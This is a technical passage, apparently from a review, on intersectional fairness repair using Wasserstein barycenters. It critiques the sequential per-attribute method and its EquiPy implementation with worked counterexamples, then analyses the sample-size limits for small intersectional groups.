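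Langbridge and colleagues give their two groups equal weights so that repair changes both groups equally on average. Montesuma (2026), in *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching*, uses equal weights for any number of groups, to ensure that "all groups are treated equally". But equal weights make the barycenter depend on how finely the population is divided. Splitting white women into two subgroups with identical scores would raise the equal-weight barycenter from 52 to 54, even though nobody's raw score had changed. If groups were weighted by population share, the same split would have no effect.

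Some methods avoid choosing weights for a barycenter. Zhou and Mareček allow any target distribution, such as the one on which a school based its existing cutoff. Wang and colleagues limit the distance between every pair of groups, which protects a 1% group as strictly as any other. The groups' weights still affect which solution is most accurate, however. *Optimal Transport under Group Fairness Constraints* (2026) mentions a 2025 approach that requires the barycenter to be about equally far from every group. In the four-group example, no target can meet this requirement exactly, because the groups' distributions have the same shape but four different means.

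### Most methods and tests involve two groups

Many of these methods define the protected attribute as having only two values. Like the examples above, *Constrained Reweighting of Distributions* (2023) does this, in a method that changes the weight of each data point. The table compares methods that need different information.

| Method | Number of groups | Needs each person's group? | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
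| Zehlike and colleagues | Any | Yes | Population shares |
| Del Barrio and colleagues | Two | Yes | Population shares |
| Zhou and Mareček | Two | No | None, since the target is a free choice |
| Langbridge and colleagues | Two, at each of two levels of another variable | Yes, or an estimate | Equal |
| *A proposal of smooth interpolation* | Two | Yes | Equal in one formula, general weights in another |
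| Montesuma | Any | Yes | Equal |

Comparing Black women with everyone else, for example, reduces an intersectional population to two groups. But this treats Black men, white women and white men as a single group, so repair would preserve the differences among them.

Two recent papers on computing barycenters do include tests that combine sex and race. Both repair the data used to train a model, not the model's scores. In *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation*, by Montesuma, Bendou and Gartrell (2025), one of seven fairness tests combines sex and race in US census records used to predict income. It compares the rates of favourable predictions for a single "privileged" group and a single "unprivileged" one. Without repair, one rate was 2.13 times the other. One version of their method reduced this ratio to 1.03, while accuracy fell from 80.8% to 79.2%.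 Because the ratio compares only two groups, it cannot show how each intersectional group fared.

Montesuma's 2026 paper includes a more informative test, which uses data from a long-running US survey of young people. This data set has four groups (Black women, Black men, other women and other men), while the paper's other three fairness data sets have two each. The model predicts whether a person's income is at least the median. Full repair reduced accuracy from 83.7% to 82.4% and raised the fairness measure from 0.84 to 1.00, where 1 is ideal.

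That measure divides each other group's rate of favourable predictions by the privileged group's rate, then averages the three ratios. Ratios of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 would also average 1.0, so a perfect result does not show that the four groups fared equally. The smallest group in this test makes up almost 13% of the 209,863 records, so the test also provides little evidence about small intersectional groups. Montesuma also measured partial repair by stopping the movement toward the barycenter early, but at the same point for every group.

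## Can one parameter per attribute replace one per group?

Giving each intersectional group its own degree of repair requires many decisions when there are several attributes. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, use one parameter per attribute instead. Their method repairs scores for one attribute, such as race, and then repairs the results for the next, such as sex. The order can change the final scores, and full repair across all intersectional groups can give different scores, although they claim otherwise on both points. The method can also leave intersectional groups' scores far apart even when its own measure of unfairness is zero.

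### The case against one combined attribute

Zehlike and colleagues instead merge race and sex into a single attribute with one value for each intersectional group. Hu and colleagues object that this treats race and sex alike, although a decision maker may want to correct one more than the other. Merging also makes it hard to tell how much of the change in scores comes from each attribute.

Another objection is that the number of intersectional groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so each group's distribution has to be estimated from fewer people. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) rejects merged attributes for the same reason. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hu and Ratz (2023) write that correcting one attribute at a time should give more precise estimates because it does not rely on small groups. They add that a decision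 maker can include a new attribute later without redoing the earlier work.

### How the sequential method works

Suppose race comes first. The method finds each applicant's rank among all people of the same race, and then averages the scores at that rank across the racial groups:

score after the race step = Σ_a p_a Q_a(F_r(s)).

Here s is the applicant's raw score and r is their race. F_r(s) is their rank among everyone of that race, Q_a gives the score at the same rank among everyone of race a, and p_a is race a's share of the population. This formula is standard full repair for a single attribute. The sex step applies it to the new scores, with women and men in place of the racial groups. Neither step uses the distribution of any intersectional group.

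For partial repair, the decision maker sets a tolerance ε for each attribute, the share of that attribute's unfairness that may remain. Each step keeps a fraction ε of the score it started with, so ε = 1 − θ. This relies on Chzhen and Schreuder's theorem that uniform repair changes the scores least for a given reduction in unfairness.

To measure unfairness for one attribute, Hu and colleagues compare each of its groups with the whole population, average the absolute difference in scores over all ranks, and take the largest result. They then add up the attributes:

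total unfairness = U_race + U_sex.

They call scores "exactly fair" if this total is zero.

### What each set of parameters can express

The saving in parameters grows quickly with the number of attributes.

| Yes-or-no attributes | One parameter per attribute | One parameter per intersectional group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | up to 4 |
| 5 | 5 | up to 32 |
| 10 | 10 | up to 1,024 |

However, one parameter per attribute can produce repairs that one parameter per group cannot. In the four-group example, the mean scores are 62 for white women, 58 for white men, 50 for Black women and 38 for Black men, with a barycenter of 52. Repairing by race within each sex, as in the previous section, removes the race gap and leaves the sex gap unchanged. White men fall from 58 to 48 and Black women rise from 50 to 56. Group-specific degrees cannot produce these scores, because they cannot move a group past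 the barycenter.

Conversely, a separate θ for Black men can raise their scores alone, which one parameter for race and one for sex cannot do. In this example, any repair by race also lowers white applicants' scores, and any repair by sex also lowers women's.

### Results on census data

Hu and colleagues tested the method on US census records of 600,041 working adults in ten Sunbelt states. About 52% were men, and 10.7% belonged to the group labelled the "minority racial class" in the paper. The tasks included predicting the logarithm of income and predicting whether income exceeded $50,000. For the second task, they compared their method with one from the widely used software package Fairlearn, which builds the fairness constraint into training. The table gives averages over ten runs. The F1 score combines two kinds of accuracy in finding high earners, and its best possible value is 1.

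| Task | Method | Accuracy | Unfairness | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, race and sex | None | Squared error 0.547 | 0.378 | – |
| | Sequential | Squared error 0.596 | 0.019 | 9 |
| Over $50,000, one attribute | None | F1 0.753 | 0.170 | – |
| | Sequential | F1 0.737 | 0.003 | 6 |
| | Fairlearn | F1 0.730 | 0.021 | 101 |
| Over $50,000, race and sex | None | F1 0.753 | 0.354 | – |
| | Sequential | F1 0.730 | 0.009 | 11 |
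| | Fairlearn | F1 0.730 | 0.207 | 355 |

The sequential method removed 95% of the measured unfairness in the income predictions and raised the squared error by 9%. It was also much faster than Fairlearn.

The comparison with Fairlearn on both attributes may be weak evidence of how Fairlearn performs when it corrects for both. If Fairlearn had corrected only the attribute from the one-attribute test, the remaining unfairness would be about 0.354 − 0.170 + 0.021 = 0.205, almost the same as the reported 0.207.

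In three further tests, Hu and colleagues did give the competing methods a merged attribute. On bank data with four attributes, unfairness was 0.03 for both the sequential method and Fairlearn. On an income data set with two attributes, it was 0.04 for the sequential method and 0.08 for Fairlearn. With ten attributes, it was 1.05 for the sequential method and 1.59 for Fairlearn, so neither came close to parity. All these tests measured unfairness as the sum of single-attribute gaps, which does not measure whether a method makes intersectional groups more equal. Hu and colleagues did not report the gaps between intersectional groups for any of them.

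### Who loses when only one attribute is repaired

The sequential method shows the effect of stopping partway through the repair. In the census data, men's median income was $17,000 higher than women's, and the racial minority's incomes were $10,000 lower than everyone else's. Repairing by race alone raised the predicted incomes of minority women but lowered those of white and other majority women. Hu and colleagues point out that the two groups of women could therefore disagree about which attribute to correct first, even if both would accept the final result.

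Their remedy is to repair race and sex at the same time, with a sex correction one-sixth the size of the race correction. This keeps women's average predicted income constant. (They state the ratio in terms of ε, but it makes sense only for the amount of correction, since ε is the share of unfairness left in place.)

The remedy protects women on average, but it doesn't protect the majority women who objected. If minority women's predictions rise while the average for all women stays the same, majority women's predictions must fall. Protecting majority women too would require a larger correction for sex.

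### Why associativity does not prove the claim

The claim about order starts from a correct result. When each person has a single score, Wasserstein barycenters are associative, so a decision maker can combine groups in stages. This works because the barycenter score at each rank is a weighted average, and averaging the averages with the right weights gives the overall average. In the four-group example, starting with gender gives 56 for women and 48 for men, which average to 52. Starting with race gives 60 for white people and 44 for Black people, which also average to 52. Hu and colleagues note that associativity fails when each person has several scores.

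The proof and the formula, however, describe different procedures. For a race step, the proof takes the barycenter of white women's and Black women's scores, and separately the barycenter of white men's and Black men's. The formula compares all white people with all Black people, so it uses each race's pooled distribution, which is a mixture of women's and men's scores rather than their barycenter. Associativity applies to barycenters, so it does not carry over to the pooled distributions.

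### A gap that the method leaves unchanged

A small example shows the consequence. Suppose four groups of equal size have score distributions of the same shape, with these means:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White | +1 | −1 |
| Black | −1 | +1 |

White people, Black people, women and men are each split evenly between a group with a mean score of +1 and a group with a mean score of −1. The four distributions are identical, so neither the race step nor the sex step changes anyone's score. Total unfairness is zero from the start, and the scores count as exactly fair, even though white women average 2 points more than Black women and Black men average 2 points more than white men.

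Full repair across intersectional groups would move every group to a mean of 0, at a transport cost of 1. Hu and colleagues state that this repair brings their total unfairness to zero at the lowest possible cost. In this example, total unfairness is already zero, so making no change has a lower cost of 0. Their proof wrongly treats zero unfairness on each attribute as if it meant the same distribution across all intersectional groups.

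This pattern matches the earlier example of fairness gerrymandering, where a classifier accepted only white women and Black men. If scores vary little within each group, a college that admits the top half would admit exactly those two groups. Hu and colleagues cite fairness gerrymandering as a reason to consider several attributes, but neither their method nor their measure detects it in this case.

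*Deep Fair Learning* (2025) also reports only single-attribute gaps, but it describes its experiment as assessing marginal (single-attribute) fairness, not intersectional fairness.

### When the order changes the result

The failure can occur even when the cancellation is imperfect. In the four-group example, with bell-shaped scores and a standard deviation of 10 in each group, repairing for race first and then sex gives means of approximately 50.3 for white women, 53.7 for white men, 53.7 for Black women and 50.3 for Black men. White women began 12 points ahead of Black women and end about 3.5 points behind. If the sex step comes first, they end about 2.4 points behind. Repair across the intersectional groups would have brought all four means to 52.

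Order can matter much more when the attributes are correlated. Suppose 800 people apply, most of the white applicants are men, most of the Black applicants are women, and scores vary very little within each group. The table gives mean scores after full repair.

| Group | Applicants | Raw score | Race, then sex | Sex, then race | Repair across intersectional groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 300 | 64 | 51.3 | 50.7 | 52 |
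| White women | 100 | 56 | 50 | 56 | 52 |
| Black men | 100 | 48 | 54 | 48 | 52 |
| Black women | 300 | 40 | 52.7 | 53.3 | 52 |

White women have the lowest average when the steps run in one order and the highest when they run in the other. The last step also partly undoes the one before it. When the race step comes first, it gives both races the same distribution, but after the sex step Black applicants average 53 and white applicants 51.

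In this example, being Black lowers the score by 16 points for both sexes, and being a woman lowers it by 8 points for both races, so the effects are purely additive. The method fails because women make up a quarter of white applicants and three-quarters of Black applicants, so the pooled distributions of the two races differ in shape. If all four groups were the same size, applying the steps in either order would bring everyone to 52. The single-attribute steps therefore always produce intersectional parity when each attribute shifts scores by a fixed amount and the attributes are statistically independent.

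The tolerances have a separate problem, which is that different tolerances can allow the same total unfairness but give scores that differ in accuracy. Hu and colleagues state that their formula gives the most accurate scores whose total unfairness stays within a limit, which is the sum of what each tolerance allows. Suppose the race and sex gaps are both 10 points, disadvantage is additive and the groups are equal in size. Removing the whole race gap and none of the sex gap moves every score by 5 points, a mean squared change of 25. Halving both gaps leaves the same total unfairness with a mean squared change of 12.5. The formula gives both results, but only the second can be the most accurate. Setting a separate limit for each attribute, as their definition of approximate fairness does, removes this contradiction.

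### Why the experiments did not reveal the problem

Hu and colleagues also tested their method on 10,000 synthetic records with three attributes, each coded as −1 or +1. The outcome was the sum of the three attributes and ten other features, plus random noise. Each attribute therefore had the same effect regardless of the others, so no disadvantage was specific to a combination. They predicted the outcome with a simple linear regression, which would have missed such a disadvantage even if one had existed.

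They found that making scores fair on two of the attributes could introduce unfairness on the third, which they attributed to correlation between attributes. But they measured this unfairness one attribute at a time, so the experiment could not show how any intersectional group fared.

The census results have the same limitation. The small total of 0.019 means the two races had nearly the same distribution of predictions, and so did the two sexes. There could still be a large gap between minority women and other women if an opposite gap among men cancelled it out. Such a gap may not exist in these data. Race and sex are close to independent in most large populations, and if their effects on income are also roughly additive, the method would work well.

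### What EquiPy computes

EquiPy, the authors' Python package, uses the same steps and the same kind of measure. Its documentation shows that it stores a score distribution and a population share for each value of each attribute, and accepts one ε per attribute. Its source code calculates unfairness by finding the largest gap for each attribute and adding these gaps up. EquiPy doesn't form an intersectional group unless the user supplies one.

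The code also differs from the published measure because, by default, it takes the largest difference between two distributions at any of 100 ranks instead of the average difference. This may partly explain why Fernandes Machado and colleagues report a total of 0.783 for uncorrected income predictions from census data, about twice the figure of Hu and colleagues. According to the documentation, the function switches to the Wasserstein distance below a sample-size threshold, but the code treats that threshold as an on-off switch, so any nonzero value selects the default, the largest difference.

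Fernandes Machado and colleagues traced unfairness through both steps:

| | Ethnicity | Sex | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.437 | 0.347 | 0.783 |
| After the ethnicity step | 0.047 | 0.338 | 0.384 |
| After the sex step | 0.073 | 0.034 | 0.106 |

The ethnicity gap rose by more than half in the sex step, though it remained far below its original level. The paper describes this as almost no increase. Correlated or interacting attributes would produce such a rise, but so could sampling error, especially as the default measure depends on the single rank with the largest difference.

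No one appears to have published a correction of the order claim or a comment on it. Charpentier (2024) repeated the claim in conference slides, beside the single-attribute formula, and Fernandes Machado and colleagues repeated it in 2025.

Users can avoid the problem without changing the software by merging race and sex into one column. The package's single-attribute function will then repair all the intersectional groups, and its unfairness function will measure the gaps between them. However, users must again apply one ε to everyone and estimate a distribution for each group. Those who prefer the sequential steps can still use a merged column to check the results.

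### Repairing one attribute within each value of the other

The procedure in the proof does reach intersectional parity. It repairs by race within each sex, then by sex across everyone. After the race step, white and Black women have the same distribution, and so do white and Black men, so pooling by sex no longer hides any racial difference. In the example with 800 applicants, the race step brings all women to 44 and all men to 60, and the sex step brings everyone to 52. The reverse order gives the same result.

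The race step in this version needs the distributions of all four intersectional groups. With more attributes, it has to compare people who match on every other attribute, so the method no longer avoids small groups. Adding a new attribute later also becomes harder, because the earlier steps should already have accounted for it.

It does keep the advantage of few parameters. The following result is an original derivation for two yes-or-no attributes and four groups of equal size, not a published theorem. It repairs by race within each sex with tolerance ε_race, and then by sex within each race with tolerance ε_sex. At every rank, a group's distance from the barycenter is the sum of a race effect, a sex effect and an effect specific to the combination. After both steps,

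- the race effect is ε_race times its original size;
- the sex effect is ε_sex times its original size;
- the combination effect is ε_race × ε_sex times its original size.

In the four-group example, the effects of race, sex and their combination are 8, 4 and 2 points. With ε_race = 0.2 and ε_sex = 0.5, they fall to 1.6, 2 and 0.2. The mean scores become 55.4 for white women, 51.8 for white men, 52.6 for Black women and 48.2 for Black men. Two parameters can therefore reduce the combination effect, but they can't control it independently. If a decision maker repairs nothing by race or sex, the combination effect also stays at 2 points, even if it is the only effect that biased measurement caused.

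A decision maker can use one parameter per attribute, but still needs data on how each intersectional group's scores are distributed, unless they can assume additive effects and independence.

### Designs between the two

In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau (2022) examined when single-attribute gaps are enough to determine intersectional ones. They studied decisions instead of scores and measured unfairness as the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' decision rates. They proved that intersectional unfairness is at most the sum of the single-attribute values if the attributes are independent both in the whole population and among the people who receive each decision.

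Under those conditions, the ratios multiply. If white applicants are accepted twice as often as Black applicants, and women 1.5 times as often as men, then white women are accepted three times as often as Black men. Small gaps can also accumulate. Ten attributes with a ratio of 1.1 each produce a ratio of about 2.6 between the best-off and worst-off groups. Adding up single-attribute gaps, as Hu and colleagues do, would make sense for a measure of this kind.

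The fairness gerrymandering example violates the second condition. Race and sex are independent among all applicants, but everyone accepted is either a white woman or a Black man, so among them race determines sex. Molina and Loiseau consider the two conditions too strong to expect in practice. For other cases, they derive limits that hold for most, but not all, comparisons between groups and that loosen as the attributes become more dependent. They also suggest merging only some of the attributes, chosen by how strongly they depend on one another, which improved their estimates of intersectional unfairness in experiments.

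In *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) train a model so that its predictions are distributed similarly both across the groups of each single attribute and across every intersectional group with enough data. Ignoring the small intersectional groups could leave gaps between the groups of a single attribute, because members of the small groups still count among all women or all Black people. The method uses one auxiliary model to detect differences, however many groups there are. It outperformed earlier methods most clearly when there were many attributes.

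Their framework also allows parity for every pair of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 180 groups defined by two attributes, compared with 1,024 groups defined by all ten. Checking pairs would detect the opposite gaps in the +1 and −1 example, but not a disadvantage that appears only when three attributes combine.

Kim and colleagues list the sequential method among existing approaches to subgroup fairness. They criticise it because adjusting scores after training may give less accurate predictions than building fairness into the model, but they do not mention that it can miss intersectional gaps.

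### Matching the design to the disadvantage

The choice between the designs depends partly on which of Crenshaw's forms of discrimination is present. If Black women face the sum of a disadvantage by race and a disadvantage by sex, one parameter for race and one for sex describe the problem well. These parameters also let a decision maker correct for one attribute more than the other, which group-specific degrees toward a single barycenter often cannot do. If Black women face a disadvantage that neither Black men nor white women share, the decision maker needs a way to correct that group separately.

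Before choosing between one parameter per attribute and one per group, a decision maker can split the unfairness in the raw scores into race, sex and combination parts, as in the previous section. The combination part is small in the original four-group example, but it makes up most of the total after white men and Black men swap scores. Parameters for race and sex therefore address nearly all of the unfairness in the original example but miss most of it after the swap. The split shows where the differences lie, but not which of them biased measurement caused, and it requires a reliable estimate for every intersectional group.

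## How large must an intersectional group be?

A few hundred people are enough to estimate a group's acceptance rate roughly, but guaranteeing near-parity after repair takes thousands. Many intersectional groups have fewer than a hundred members. Small groups also appear further from the barycenter than they are, so a rule that sets θ by distance repairs them too much.

### How quickly groups shrink

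In the law school records that Zehlike and colleagues used, the American Indian students would form two groups of about 55 if split evenly by sex. Dividing all 21,792 students by seven ethnicities, two sexes, two disability statuses and five age bands would create 140 groups with an average of 156 students. But if the other attributes were spread evenly within each ethnicity, each of the 20 white groups would have about 915 students and each of the 20 American Indian groups about five.

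Other attributes divide people into even smaller groups. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) considers a survey with six options for religion, seven for race, 20 for country of origin and three for sexual orientation. That makes 2,520 combinations, with fewer than nine law students in each on average.

Common test data have the same problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) point out in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that some groups defined by race and sex have fewer than 50 members in a standard US census data set of 48,842 people. Many groups defined by race and ten-year age band contain only one person.

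Researchers often avoid small groups by merging categories. *Intersectional Divergence* (Germino, Moniz and Chawla, 2025) divides 20,802 of the law school records by sex and by whether the student is white, so its smallest group has 1,577 members. But results for non-white women as a whole cannot show how American Indian women fare.

### Testing acceptance rates

If a group of n people has an acceptance rate p, the 95% margin of error is approximately

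1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

A rate of 20% in a group of 55 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If a much larger group has a rate of 25%, the observed ratio of the two rates is four fifths, but the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.2. Narrowing that range to between 0.7 and 0.9 would take almost 1,000 people in the smaller group. If the 55 were all the applicants, 20% is their exact rate, and the margin describes how similar applicants might fare under the same procedure in future.

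Comparing many groups also produces apparent disparities where none exist. If 140 groups of 156 people all have a true acceptance rate of 20%, the lowest observed rate will typically be about 12% and the highest about 28% by chance alone. The lowest rate is then less than half the highest.

Lum and colleagues found this upward bias in all six summary measures of group differences that they examined. For the variance, they give its exact size:

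expected variance of observed rates = variance of true rates + average squared standard error.

They simulated 100 groups of 50 people and a model that was right 80% of the time for every group. By this formula, the observed accuracies have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, even though the true accuracies are identical. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance gives a corrected estimate of how much the true accuracies vary.

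The uncertainty around that estimate also needs correcting. Analysts often measure uncertainty by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing new samples from the data and recalculating the result. Each redraw adds sampling error a second time, so Lum and colleagues subtract nearly twice as much. In the simulation, 95% intervals with no correction or a single correction never contained the true variance, while those with the double correction contained it 99.7% of the time. In the census data, the uncorrected intervals showed clear differences by race and by age in how often a model identified high earners. After the double correction, the data were compatible with no difference.

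Larger groups can provide indirect evidence about smaller ones. Intersectional parity guarantees parity on each attribute alone and, as *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) notes, on any subset of the attributes. If American Indian students as a whole fail a parity test, at least one intersectional group must therefore lack parity. Passing the test does not show that the smaller groups have parity.

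### Estimating ranks

Repair needs more than an average, because it moves each person according to their rank within their group. For a new applicant at the true median of a group of 55, the estimated rank has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it could easily be anywhere from the 37th to the 63rd percentile. The resulting error in the fully repaired score is approximately

√(u(1 − u)/n) ÷ (density of the barycenter at rank u).

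The error is larger for the highest and lowest scorers because the density is lower in the tails. The table assumes a bell-shaped barycenter with a standard deviation of 10 points. Its last column gives a guarantee from *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) on the largest gap between two groups' acceptance rates at any cutoff, where n is the size of the smaller group.

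| People in the group | Standard error at the median | Standard error at the 95th percentile | Guaranteed limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.2 points | 0.3 points | 8 percentage points |
| 500 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 27 |
| 156 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 48 |
| 55 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 80 |

Under partial repair, this error is proportional to θ, because the raw score is known exactly and only the barycenter score depends on the estimated rank. At θ = 0.5, the standard error at the median for a group of 55 is about 0.8 points, compared with 1.7 under full repair. Giving a small group more repair therefore also adds random error to its members' scores. Members with similar scores share the same error, so it does not average out across the group.

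Chzhen and colleagues prove that the expected gap after full repair is at most 6/√(n + 1), where n is the number of people in the smaller group. The guarantee holds for any score distribution and any underlying model, because their procedure adds a tiny amount of noise to break ties. The bound is uninformative for groups of 35 or fewer, and guaranteeing an expected gap of at most 5 percentage points requires about 14,400 people in the smaller group.

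Actual gaps are usually smaller. Their procedure uses half of each group's records to estimate ranks and the other half to estimate quantiles. With this split, the expected largest gap between a group of 55 and a very large group is about 17 points, by a standard approximation. They also prove that these errors nearly cancel when averaged over all the samples an analyst might have drawn, leaving a gap at any given cutoff of at most 2/(n + 2), or 3.5 points for a group of 55. But a lender uses only one sample, and the errors in that sample affect every applicant until the lender estimates the distributions again.

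Zehlike and colleagues suggest sorting scores into wider intervals when groups are small. The LSAT scores in their data take 38 values, so a group of 55 people would average fewer than two per value. Intervals of five points would raise the average to about seven per interval, but the method would then treat everyone in an interval as tied.

### Average accuracy hides the smallest groups

Chzhen and colleagues also derive a limit on the average error in repaired scores. If the underlying model is accurate and the scores are suitably spread out, the part of the limit that comes from estimating the groups' distributions is proportional to

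w₁/√n₁ + w₂/√n₂ + … + w_G/√n_G,

where w_k is group k's population share and n_k is its number of records. With equal-sized groups, this sum grows with the square root of the number of groups. Moving from two groups to 140 makes it about eight times as large, and it would take 70 times as many people to undo the increase.

A small group barely affects the sum, even when its own error is large. For the 55 American Indian women among the 21,792 law students, 1/√n is 0.13, but multiplying by their population share reduces it to 0.0003. A repair method can therefore be very accurate on average and still be unreliable for them.

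*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) shows how the barycenter's weights affect the part of the error limit that comes from estimating how to move the scores. This part depends on the smallest value of n_k/w_k, where n_k is the number of people in group k and w_k is the group's weight. That value acts as an effective sample size. If 10,000 people form groups of 45%, 45%, 9% and 1%, the effective sample size is 10,000 with population weights and 100/0.25 = 400 with equal weights.

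If the estimate of a small group's median is off by 1.7 points, the barycenter shifts by 0.4 points for everyone when the group has a quarter of the weight, but by only 0.004 points when it has 0.25%. Equal weights give a small group more influence on the barycenter, but they also pass more of its estimation error on to the other groups.

### Why small groups look too far from the barycenter

Random errors move some estimated quantiles up and others down. The Wasserstein distance squares these errors, so errors in either direction add to the measured distance. Papp and Sherlock (2022), in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*, give an extreme example. If an analyst draws one score from each of two identical distributions, the expected squared distance between the two samples is twice the variance, although the true distance is zero.

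For evenly spread scores, the bias has a simple form. If a group's distribution has the same shape as the barycenter and the barycenter is known accurately, the expected estimate of the squared distance is

true squared distance + 2σ²/n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The table applies this to a group that is 2 points from the barycenter, with σ = 10. The last column uses the earlier rule that no group may remain more than c points away, θ = max(0, 1 − c/W), with c = 2. The group already meets this limit, so the correct θ is 0.

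| People in the group | Bias in squared distance | Apparent distance | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 2.01 | less than 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.4 | 2.10 | 0.05 |
| 156 | 1.3 | 2.30 | 0.13 |
| 55 | 3.6 | 2.76 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 40 | 6.63 | 0.70 |

Two equally disadvantaged groups would thus receive very different degrees of repair only because they differ in size. If the small group's scores are above the barycenter, the excess repair lowers them.

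If θ is instead set to the share of a group's distance that comes from biased measurement, an inflated distance makes θ too low. For example, if biased measurement accounts for 1 of the 2 points, the right θ is 0.5, but a group of 55 would get about 0.36. The priority rule, θ = λ/(1 + λ), does not use the distance, so the inflation does not affect it.

Papp and Sherlock propose a correction, which they developed for checking simulations, not for fairness. For a group of 55, an analyst would draw two random samples of 55 scores from the barycenter. The corrected estimate is the squared distance between the group and the first sample, minus the squared distance between the two samples. The analyst does not have to split the small group's own data.

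The corrected estimate is right on average if the group and the barycenter differ only by a shift. It tends to be too high if the group's scores are more spread out than the barycenter, and too low if they are less spread out. The correction also doesn't remove noise. With a true squared distance of 4, the standard error for a group of 55 is still more than 5, so the corrected estimate can be negative.

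A statistical test can account for this noise. Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2018) derived one for the distance between two samples of different sizes and used it to assess a classifier's fairness. A decision maker could raise θ only when a group's distance is clearly above the limit, but many small groups would then receive no repair because they have too little data.

Collecting more data reduces the error slowly. Bobkov and Ledoux (2020), in *One-Dimensional Empirical Measures, Order Statistics, and Kantorovich Transport Distances*, show that the distance between a sample and its true distribution typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n or more slowly, so halving it takes at least four times as many people. The error shrinks much more slowly when each person has several scores, which Zehlike and colleagues' method also allows. At the rate Papp and Sherlock cite, halving the average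 error in the squared distance takes about six times as many people when each has five scores, and 32 times as many when each has ten.

### Guarantees that weaken with group size

One response to small samples is to promise less to small groups. In their work on fairness gerrymandering, Kearns and colleagues limit the product of a group's size and its disparity:

(group's population share) × |group's acceptance rate − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ.

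With γ = 1%, a group containing half the population may differ from the overall rate by 2 points, and a group containing a tenth of it by 10 points. For groups of 1% or less, the limit allows any difference. An analyst can check this limit accurately even for tiny groups, because multiplying by the group's small population share also shrinks the error. For a group of 55 law students, the 11-point margin of error becomes 0.03 points. The next section discusses the moral question of whether small groups should count for less.

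The condition applies to a large collection of groups, often too many to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violation is equivalent to a prediction problem. If a classifier accepts half of all people, an auditor can pick a group with an above-average acceptance rate and guess that the classifier accepts its members and rejects everyone else. The guess is right with probability

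½ + 2 × (population share) × (difference from the overall rate).

In the earlier example, the classifier accepts only Black men and white women. Black men are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 percentage points above average, so the guess is right 75% of the time. For a group with the same disparity but only 0.25% of the population, the guess is right 50.25% of the time, barely better than chance.

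This prediction problem is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary machine learning methods often handle it well. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the resulting training method as a game in which a learner proposes a classifier and an auditor finds the group with the worst violation. The game converges to the most useful random mixture of classifiers that satisfies the condition, so the method produces a new classifier rather than a degree of repair.

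A decision maker could adapt the condition to set θ by limiting population share times distance from the barycenter:

θ_k = max(0, 1 − γ/(w_k W_k)).

In the earlier example with unequal group sizes and population weights, γ = 0.4 gives θ = 0.72 for white women, 0.50 for Black women and 0 for both groups of men. Black men, who make up 1% of the population, are by far the furthest from the barycenter but receive no repair, so this approach fails the small groups that group-specific repair is supposed to help.

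*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* recommends Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy because it needs less data, but this measure has a similar weakness. It is the largest difference in any subgroup's share between two sets of people, such as those accepted and those rejected. If a college accepts half its applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 0.25% of the applicants, the group's share is 0% among those accepted and 0.5% among those rejected, a discrepancy of only half a percentage point.

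Kim and colleagues instead protect the smallest intersectional groups only as part of larger ones, because near-equal results for a few people in a sample do not guarantee fairness in the population. Under the same approach, American Indian women could receive the θ estimated for all American Indian students, but this would not account for any disadvantage specific to American Indian women.

### Smoothing small groups' acceptance rates

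Differential fairness, the measure based on the ratio between the best-off and worst-off groups, is very sensitive to small samples. If a group of five people has no acceptances, the ratio is infinite. Foulds and colleagues, who proposed the measure, therefore use a Bayesian estimate that adds a few imaginary people to each group:

smoothed acceptance rate = (number accepted + α)/(n + 2α).

Smoothing with α = 1 changes the acceptance rate of a group of 55 with 11 acceptances from 20% to 21%, and that of a group of five with no acceptances from 0% to 14%. For very small groups, the choice of α matters more than the data. If a group's only member is rejected, the smoothed rate is 33% with α = 1 and 8% with α = 0.1. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* objects that smoothing makes the measure uninformative when there are many attributes, because α determines its value.

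A decision maker could use the smoothed rates to set θ, for example by raising a group's θ until its rate reaches four fifths of the highest. But the formula pulls every rate toward 50%. If the overall acceptance rate is 20%, the smallest groups will tend to appear better off than larger groups and receive too little repair. Pulling their rates toward the overall rate, or toward those of similar groups, would avoid this.

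### Pooling information across groups

American Indian women share attributes with other women and with American Indian men, so data on those groups provide some information about American Indian women. Germino and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Herlihy and colleagues that uses regression to estimate a model's performance in intersectional groups, with confidence intervals, and works well even with small samples.

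A simple version shows how such pooling could supply a θ. A regression first predicts each group's average score from its attributes. For the 140 law school groups, a model in which each attribute has a fixed effect has 13 parameters, and one that also includes every pair of attributes has 58. The analyst then combines the group's own average with the prediction:

pooled average = B × own average + (1 − B) × predicted average,

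B = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n).

Here τ is the typical difference between a group's true average and its prediction. One way to estimate τ² is to apply Lum and colleagues' single correction to the differences that remain after the regression, subtracting sampling error from their variance. If σ = 10 and τ = 2, a group's own average gets a weight of more than 99% if the group has 5,000 people, 69% if it has 55 and 17% if it has five.

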